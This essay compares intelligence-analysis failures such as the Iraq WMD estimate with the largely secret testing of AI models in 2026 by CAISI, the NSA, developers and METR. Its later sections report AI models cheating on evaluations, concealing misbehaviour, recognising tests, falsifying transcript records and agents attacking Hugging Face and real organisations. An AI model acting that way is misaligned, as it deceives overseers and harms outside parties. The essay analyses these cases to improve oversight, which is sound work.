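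Most information about how well validation works is secret, but the known failures are serious. In December 2009 a Jordanian doctor whom the CIA believed to be a promising informant on al-Qaeda blew himself up at its base in Khost, Afghanistan, and killed seven people who worked for the agency. An internal review found that a Jordanian officer had warned a CIA officer about him weeks earlier, but that the CIA officer had not passed the warning on. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that FBI staff who validated informants had been discouraged from writing down their conclusions.

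### Permission to know that a file exists

Directive 501, ODNI's *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information Within the Intelligence Community* (2009), reversed the old presumption about access and gave agencies a "responsibility to provide". Cleared staff with a relevant job should be able to search for information and learn that it exists, even if they cannot read it. When they ask for the contents, the official in charge must presume that they need to know, and can refuse only in writing and for specific reasons. An analyst who is refused can appeal to a review board and ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence.

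The official must weigh the danger to the source against the danger of refusing, which includes "incomplete or erroneous analytic judgments". This requirement follows the Commission's chapter *Information sharing*, which called for common principles of risk management to settle the conflict between sharing information and protecting sources.

Under this rule, an Air Force analyst in 2002 might have discovered that the CIA had more information about the drone mapping software and demanded to see it. But an agency head is allowed to hide the existence of information if revealing it would endanger a source, and the exemption stands until the Director decides otherwise. The CIA would probably have claimed this exemption for its information about the software. An appeal could also have taken longer than the nineteen days the agencies took to produce the estimate.

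### Testing the analysts' methods

The agencies train analysts in structured techniques meant to counter bias. The best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

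Analysis of competing hypotheses seems well suited to preventing the Iraq error. A tanker truck at a depot fits both chemical weapons and fire safety, so on the technique's grid it would count as evidence for neither. The experiments are discouraging, though. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that the technique reduced people's tendency to favour their first theory only among participants with no professional experience of analysis.

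Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, divided 50 British analysts into two groups and trained one in the technique. The trained group was slightly less accurate on a probability problem. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

Both experiments were small and used artificial problems with all the evidence supplied, so they cannot show whether a grid would prompt someone to ask who had met Curveball. But they suggest that managers should not treat a completed grid as proof that analysts have reconsidered anything.

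### Volunteers against cleared analysts

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which teams forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and recruited thousands of volunteers. IARPA scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores were better. A forecast of 80% scored 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't.

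The project's volunteer forecasters did about as well as cleared intelligence analysts when both groups used prediction markets. People often cite a larger gap as proof that secrets add little. In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's best forecasters had done about 30% better than analysts who could read secret material. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) traced this figure to a comparison between the project's best statistical method for combining forecasts and a prediction market open only to cleared staff. Much of the gap came from that method.

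A tie is still a striking result for people working from public sources. But the questions had to be ones that would have clear answers within months, such as whether a leader would leave office by a given date. On a different kind of question, such as whether Iraq had weapons in hidden factories, one good secret source could be more useful than extensive news coverage.

Analysts can also forecast well inside a secret institution. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what would not, and their main fault was underconfidence. Managers could measure this only because the forecasts were specific enough to check. American agencies could score their own estimates the same way, but Directive 203 does not require them to.

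### The Iran estimate of 2007

In November 2007 the Council completed an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme under the new procedures. Its public key judgments stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. A table compared this with the 2005 estimate's judgment that Iran was determined to build a bomb. The Energy Department and the Council itself were less confident that the halt covered the whole programme, and the key judgments included this near the top. According to the *New York Times*, the CIA had also considered whether Iran had planted the new evidence.

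The estimate drew fierce criticism. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret enrichment, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, objected that Iran had paused the least important part of the work, since making enough enriched uranium is the hardest step. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, accused the estimate's drafters of writing policy in the guise of intelligence. President Bush later wrote that the estimate had tied his hands on military action.

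The main finding has held up fairly well. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, that some activities took place afterwards, and that there was no credible sign of any after 2009. Iranian nuclear files that Israel seized in 2018 led David Albright and others to argue that Iran had dispersed the programme more than halted it.

The critics had a good point about presentation. Fingar later explained that the drafters had not expected publication and had written for officials who already knew about the enrichment. Defenders of the 2002 key judgments had made a similar argument, that a careful reader would have found the rest. The new procedures improved the handling of sources and dissent, but the first sentence still misled people who read little else.

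### Can procedure solve the problem?

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable and that every procedural fix creates its own problems. If analysts always assume the worst, they raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. Giving every agency a hearing lets a president pick the view he likes, and people soon treat a permanent devil's advocate as a formality. Robert Jervis similarly thought that better methods would not have changed the best guess about Iraq's weapons.

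The experiments on structured techniques and the failure at Khost support the view that intelligence failures are inevitable. But failures can be inevitable and still become rarer or less serious. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved tournament forecasts by 6 to 11% over four years. A wrong forecast is also less serious when the forecaster admits doubt. On the tournament's scale, where lower scores are better, stating as fact that Iraq has weapons scores 1 if it has none, while giving a 70% probability scores 0.49.

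Betts favoured modest improvements, so the disagreement is partly about what to expect from them. Procedures can lead analysts to state less confidence and show readers why, but they depend on officials who will tolerate the resulting assessment.

### The safeguards in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the U.S. operations of the gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members. The Council's paper recorded the FBI's partial dissent. E-mails published by the *New York Times* show that Joe Kent, Director Tulsi Gabbard's chief of staff, had asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the paper against her or the President, but the Council kept its main judgment.

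In May Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting chairman, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Other analysts could easily conclude that the two were dismissed because of the Venezuela paper, though the timing doesn't prove it. In August she announced that she would cut her office by more than 40% and close its External Research Council, which she accused of bringing partisan priorities into intelligence.

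Gabbard resigned in June 2026. The acting Director, Bill Pulte, began mass firings that month, according to Outside the Beltway's *Hundreds Purged From Office of Director of National Intelligence* (2026). Shortly before the November midterm elections, The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* reported that the CIA had stopped writing assessments with the Council, amid a feud with Gabbard's office. One current and two former officials said some analysts now avoided contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation.

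The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the Council's work. Another version of the report, *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, quoted an official saying the CIA had recently resumed writing some papers with the Council. Jay Clayton, the current Director, has restored some briefings. So cooperation has partly recovered, although the claims on both sides come largely from unnamed officials.

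Curlee (2026) wrote in *What They Want to Hear* that the Trump White House had declassified selected raw reports in July to support claims of election interference that finished analysis would not support. Julia Curlee is a former CIA analyst whom the White House dismissed from its National Security Council staff, so she is a critic with a personal grievance, but the gap she identified is real. Directive 203 binds analysts but does not stop politicians from publishing raw reports instead.

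According to the U.S. Code, Congress ended the annual briefings on reviews of finished papers in December 2025, but required a fuller yearly report on complaints to the ombudsmen, including a list of the papers concerned. It also made training in the standards a separate course that must teach analysts how to complain.

Intelligence staff will get a new yearly survey about objectivity. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows that the original proposal would have sent the results to Congress. The provision of the U.S. Code that requires the survey doesn't require anyone to send Congress the results.

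*Politicizing Intelligence* (Outside the Beltway, July 2026) reported on a survey in which CIA analysts worried about political influence on their objectivity. Such surveys may reveal more than counts of complaints, because frightened analysts are unlikely to complain, and a year with few complaints could reflect either good work or fear. The requirements for training and complaint reports expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews them.

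## How AI model safety is judged in secret today

Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, it usually runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could seriously help someone cause harm, such as by building a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Government bodies in the United States and Britain also run some tests, mostly by agreement with the companies. Outsiders can read many of the conclusions but little of the evidence behind them.

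### State secrets and company secrets

A government classifies information when an official decides that disclosing it would damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then read it, and leaking it can be a crime. Company confidentiality rests on contracts and trade-secret law. A company withholds its training methods because rivals would copy them. It withholds the details of dangerous tests because readers might misuse them. The company can choose to show either to an outsider at any time, usually under a nondisclosure agreement.

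Company confidentiality and government classification can both apply to the same test. Officials who receive a model under a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to publish what they learn about it, and the company is not allowed to publish anything the officials have classified.

Company confidentiality hides more of the testing than government classification does, because companies do most of it, though nobody has published a count. Confidentiality covers the raw results behind published scores on biology, chemistry and hacking, and the internal papers that recommend a decision. Classification covers most of the nuclear testing and, since June 2026, the American government's own tests of hacking ability.

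Nuclear weapons are a special case because American law treats information about their design as classified from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. A company's staff therefore can't freely write a realistic test or mark the answers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 that the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration evaluated its models for nuclear risk. It added that it did not publish the results. (A system card is the safety report a developer issues with a model.)

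The two organisations have shown that they can release part of such work. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had built with the Energy Department to spot dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. The department supplied a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share them with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic tested the filter on several hundred invented prompts and reported that the filter caught about 95% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. The public has seen these results but not the list, so nobody outside can tell whether the invented prompts resembled what a real weapons builder would ask.

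### Who tests, and what they can see

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined them in May 2026.

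Developers often give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Otherwise, testers could mistake a model's trained refusals for a lack of capability. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through a task force that CAISI convenes. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet available to the public. It has no power to stop a release, though Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* suggested that the reviews could affect how and when models are released.

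CAISI used to be the most open of the American testers, but that may have changed. On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining it in. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, then wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, and asked them to let it publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He cited two published evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, both concerning DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI's pre-release evaluations of American models bear most directly on whether those models are safe to sell, but they are much harder for the public to inspect.

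The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, has gained influence. In May 2026 the Washington Post reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model.

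The NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos to test American military defences and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Anthropic initially withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability. The agency's staff therefore know a great deal about what such models can do, but the agency also has an interest in keeping access to them.

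Access can differ between agencies of the same government. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI could use the preview version of Mythos, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, also tests models by agreement with their developers. In 2024 it said that it was not a regulator and that it would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that British intelligence officials said they got access to Mythos through the institute.

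| Tester | Main subject | How it gets the model | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | All the main risks | They built it | A summary written by the company |
| CAISI | National security risks, including hacking | Voluntary agreements, often with safeguards reduced | Some reports until mid-2026; its freedom to publish is now in doubt |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons | Partnerships with developers | That the testing happens, and occasional summaries |
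| NSA | Hacking | Several possible arrangements, mostly undisclosed | The order that set up the testing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and safeguards | Voluntary agreements | Selected results |

Private research groups also test models for the leading developers. They see what the developer chooses to give them and usually sign confidentiality agreements first.

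### The October 2024 memorandum no longer applies

Many descriptions of this system still rely on a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. It made CAISI's predecessor the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. In it, Biden also directed the NSA to develop classified tests of hacking ability and the Energy Department to test for nuclear and radiological risks.

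President Trump replaced Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the new memorandum as a shift from careful governance to fast adoption.

Most of it concerns AI that the military and the intelligence agencies use. It gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels". The White House would review these methods before any publication. It also promised a classified annex within 90 days, so the public text may not contain all the rules.

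Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued three days earlier, covered testing companies' models for hacking ability. Neither document's public text orders similar testing for nuclear, chemical or biological risks. The Energy Department and CAISI can continue that testing under their agreements with developers, but the published instruction that supported the nuclear tests is no longer in effect.

### A cyber threshold that outsiders cannot read

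*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold to become a "covered frontier model". The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

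The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Just Security noted that the order does not expressly state the purpose of the 30 days, though press reports suggested that officials would use them to find and address vulnerabilities.

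Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, even though the rest of the scheme is voluntary. It quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who called the benchmark one "you can't see or contest". Developers probably cannot opt out once a model is on sale, because the NSA can test it as any other customer could. To test an unreleased model, the agency would normally need the developer's cooperation.

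The administration finished the framework in early August 2026, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by 13 October. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that the White House intended to keep it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed several things that remain unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute might no longer see American models before their release.

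One known exclusion from the programme is open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download and alter. The White House told the major developers about this exclusion in August. On the same day the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. Outside researchers can examine open-weight models freely, but developers cannot recall them after release if a test finds something dangerous.

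The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Events in June gave that criticism some support. The government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". De Mooy wrote that the export-control order behind the ban shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The administration later lifted the restrictions, but developers may still not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

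### From test to decision: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the definition OpenAI published in April 2025, a model is Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many important, well-defended real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

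Under the April 2025 rules, OpenAI's staff test a model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own senior people. The group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. OpenAI promised to publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for a major release, but it reserved the right to shorten or redact this material to protect safety or its intellectual property.

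| Step | What is published | What is withheld | Who outside can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining "Critical" | The definition | Internal discussion of where to set it | Anyone can criticise the wording |
| Testing the model | Summary results | Many of the tasks, full records of the attempts, and the model without safeguards | Testers whom OpenAI admits |
| Advising on the level | The group's role | Its report and any disagreement | Experts, if the group decides to consult them |
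| Deciding | The level and a summary of the reasons | Discussion among the leaders and the board committee | Regulators, within narrow legal limits |
| Restricting access | The general policy | Details of the safeguards that would help an attacker | Users can test only the version they receive |
| Designation by the NSA | The executive order | The threshold, the tests and normally the result | Cleared officials |

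OpenAI's rules allow for outside review at two points, both at the company's discretion, so an outsider who suspects a mistake cannot demand it. If OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may also seek an independent opinion on the evidence.

California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it lets them redact material to protect trade secrets, public safety and national security. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate the most capable models sold in Europe, but neither law entitles the public to see the evidence.

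Outsiders have less reason to doubt a "Critical" rating than a reassuring one, because a company that calls its own product dangerous takes on extra costs and scrutiny. The same month, Anthropic made a reassuring judgment about a different risk, concluding that its model Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. To assess that judgment, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to get dangerous help from the model, because a dangerous model can also score low if the testing is weak. Details such as the exact questions and the model's full answers would settle this, but they are also the details a company has the best safety reason to withhold.

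### Auditors, embedded evaluators and a task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one page long. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

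Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. It also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

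The clause on auditors is narrow. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it as covering whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that a company had run every test it planned without having to ask whether those tests could detect the danger. None of the clauses on controls and audits requires anyone to publish the auditor's report, and each company can choose its own auditor.

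The signatories conceded that it might make sense to turn these steps into law. Illinois state law already includes an audit requirement, which a company cannot abandon at will as it could the accord. In Congress, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of the most advanced systems, according to De Mooy.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged in September to embed outside evaluators. The pledges came as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the development of new models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed that call, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Unlike someone who receives only the finished summary, an embedded evaluator could watch a test as it happens and ask to see a transcript. But a pledge to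 admit evaluators does not by itself entitle them to read internal reports or publish criticism without the company's permission.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It will deal with AI developers, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

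Clayton said the group had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. He has already described one risk, saying, "The risk of not being first is high." Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* added that the group would review how the government learns of AI breaches, hacks and other incidents. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff.

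## Whether secret AI safety judgments would repeat the error

In the Iraq case, secrecy kept warnings from some of the people who could have used them, though shared assumptions probably contributed more to the failure. Much of the evidence about the safety of AI models is also secret. Some think this secrecy will remove the criticism that catches errors. Others reply that a model is much easier to examine than an informant, so testers working in secret can find their own mistakes. People also disagree about whether testers would overstate danger, as the agencies did when they called a disarmed country dangerous. Testers may be more likely to call a dangerous model safe.

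### A few dozen people in the room

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every kind of mental work. He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months because it fears a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown.

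Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. The White House would hesitate to bring in many outside experts, because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system with goals its makers did not intend, run by people who believe it is safe.

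He used to think openness would speed up a race that the most careless developer would win. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard even under secrecy, and that China's government would find out through spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He now wants developers to publish what their best systems can do and why they consider them safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to models that a company uses only internally, and employees could criticise the safety case in public. The public would not get the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but expects ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to go into checking.

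Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a more modest argument in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), about AI systems that people already use. Software companies have long accepted reports of security holes from outside researchers, but AI developers had no comparable system. Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. The last proposal addresses a problem much like the one with the Iraqi major, where a fabrication notice existed but did not reach the people using his report. Such a reporting system would not help much with an unreleased model or a classified test, because outsiders would have no access to the thing being judged.

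Kokotajlo's figure for the extra brainpower is a guess, and it counts everyone who could check, which may be far more people than actually do. One recent public AI test stayed in wide use for eighteen months despite serious faults, even though thousands of people could read it.

### A model can take the test again

American officers could not question Curveball until 2004, but a tester can give an AI model the same task hundreds of times, change one word of the instructions and keep a transcript of every attempt. Repeated attempts matter a good deal when success is rare. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts (an invented figure), testers who try eight times have a 66% chance of seeing no success, while those who try a hundred times have less than a 1% chance. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, typically gives a model eight attempts at each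 task. That is reasonable for estimating an average over some 230 tasks, but too few to rule out a rare success at one of them.

Cleared experts can also know things that outsiders don't. A chemist or an engineer without access to weapons secrets may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a weapon would work, and few people outside government know which military networks are weakest. Anthropic's work with the Energy Department on nuclear risks is one example of drawing on such knowledge.

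Secrecy can make the tests more reliable. If test questions are public, a developer may train a model on them, even by accident, and the model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Britain's AI Security Institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent gaming, and METR publishes only about 15% of its tasks.

METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes half the time. When METR recalculated the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks, it fell from about twelve hours to about seven. If those tasks had been secret, METR would not have needed to ask Anthropic whether it had trained the model on them. Anthropic said it had not, and METR suspected that the gap came from a few tasks of a kind the model happened to be good at.

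The aluminium tubes are a better test of this argument than Curveball. The CIA ran 31 spin tests without involving the Energy Department's centrifuge engineers and still held to the wrong conclusion. Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for choosing the wrong test.

A model can also be harder to retest than a tube. METR (2026) observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation it was taking, so a second run may only show again how it behaves when it recognises a test. Developers can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did when it deactivated and encrypted an internal research model after agents running mostly on it attacked another company in July 2026.

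### When a clean result is the worry

AI developers have more reason to miss a danger than to imagine one, because finding one can delay a product they want to sell. Kokotajlo expects the people in charge to be motivated to believe they have not been taking huge risks. Weak testing also makes developers more likely to miss a danger.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, since a company that detects and reports such faults would probably notice worse ones. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

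This sounds uncomfortably like the agencies' reasoning about Iraqi concealment, but METR's position is consistent, unlike theirs. If visible minor faults make a hidden major fault less likely, their absence must make one somewhat more likely. The agencies counted both suspicious activity and the lack of it as evidence against Iraq. METR's position still shares a practical difficulty with theirs, because a well-behaved model and a very good deceiver would look the same on an ordinary test.

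Researchers can test how access affects review by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. The fourth team, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence that access affects what reviewers find.

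Safety judgments can err toward false alarm as well as false reassurance. A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had made recent models look more capable than they were. The intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear work in 1990, then overestimated it in 2002. Testers could overcorrect in the same way after a summer of AI hacking incidents.

### Five mechanisms side by side

| Mechanism | In the Iraq case | In AI testing | Where the likeness fails |
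|---|---|---|---|
| One source | Curveball supplied most of the detail on mobile plants | A safety rating may depend on one set of test tasks | Testers can write new tasks and try again, whereas nobody could produce a second Curveball |
| A controller who also judges | The CIA competed with other agencies and decided what they could read | Developers test their own models and choose what outsiders see; the NSA sets a secret threshold and also uses the models | The CIA had no product to sell; outsiders can examine a model, with its safeguards, once it is on sale |
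| Stripped caveats | "We judge" disappeared from the key judgments | A wide range of results becomes one score, or a yes or no on a threshold | Some testers publish ranges and data, so readers can recalculate the score |
| Shared assumptions | Nearly everyone believed Iraq was armed | Testers may assume that a low score means low ability, or that the test marks answers correctly | Experts disagree openly about AI risk, and no single belief dominates as it did in 2002 |
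| Dissent without a route upward | Doubts about Powell's informants stopped at a CIA task force | Early signs of trouble at OpenAI did not reach the right leaders | OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test within hours, while Powell's speech was about to begin |

AI is worse in one way that the table leaves out, because a capable model may be able to change the record of its own test. Curveball could lie, but he could not alter the German intelligence service's files about him. METR estimated that, in the July attack, AI agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The falsifications it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-disguised ones.

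### How testers found their mistakes

There is now a short public record of errors in AI testing, including failures to keep the models under control.

| Error | Who found it | With what access | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical mistake in METR's time horizons | METR corrected it without naming who noticed | Everything; the code and results were also public | About a year after METR introduced the method |
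| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks | METR | The model and its raw reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement | METR caught it during the evaluation |
| Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which had published the test | The tasks and records of models' attempts | Eighteen months |
| Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, after another group had found models copying answers | The tasks and records of models' attempts | Some months after OpenAI recommended it |
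| Anthropic's models breaking into real organisations during tests | Anthropic disclosed it | Its own evaluations | Three to four months after the earliest case |
| OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI then traced it to its own agents | Each company's own systems | Three days after the attack ended, then four more |

The list is too short to compare secret testing with open testing, and it contains only errors that somebody found and disclosed. Classified testers have published nothing comparable. Still, the individual cases give some evidence about which kinds of access helped.

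METR fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of completing a task is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which the chance is one half), and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Before METR corrected it, the software also penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat.

The penalty distorted the time horizons of the best models most, because METR had no tasks longer than thirty hours to constrain the long end of their curves. Removing it in March 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. That change was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published, which was often a factor of two in both directions, so a reader who had paid attention to those ranges would not have been badly misled.

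Many readers overlooked the caveats. In a January post (METR 2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that people had overstated the precision of the measurements and drawn conclusions the evidence did not fully support. As with the estimate, the caveats existed but did not reach the public.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the code and raw data, so anyone could have found the penalty. Outsiders used the published material to find other weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks that took a human between one and four hours, although the leading models' progress in 2025 fell in that range. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected that the ranges for GPT-4 and the much better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped. Both criticisms depended on METR publishing details that a classified tester could withhold.

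METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it excluded them. The statistical range around the 71-hour estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours.

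METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement. An official who received only the first number would not have known that another way of counting gave a result more than twenty times higher. The first number may also be the wrong one for a safety decision, because breaking into the marking system, which counts as cheating in a programming test, is close to what testers want to measure in a test of hacking ability.

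METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied partly on the general trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR had much better access than the CIA's one-day contractors, who worked from their client's material, but here it also depended on the organisation it was reviewing.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model real programming problems and runs hidden checks on its solutions. OpenAI published the test in August 2024, and developers used it widely to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the test's problems in training.

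OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another testing group, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' past records.

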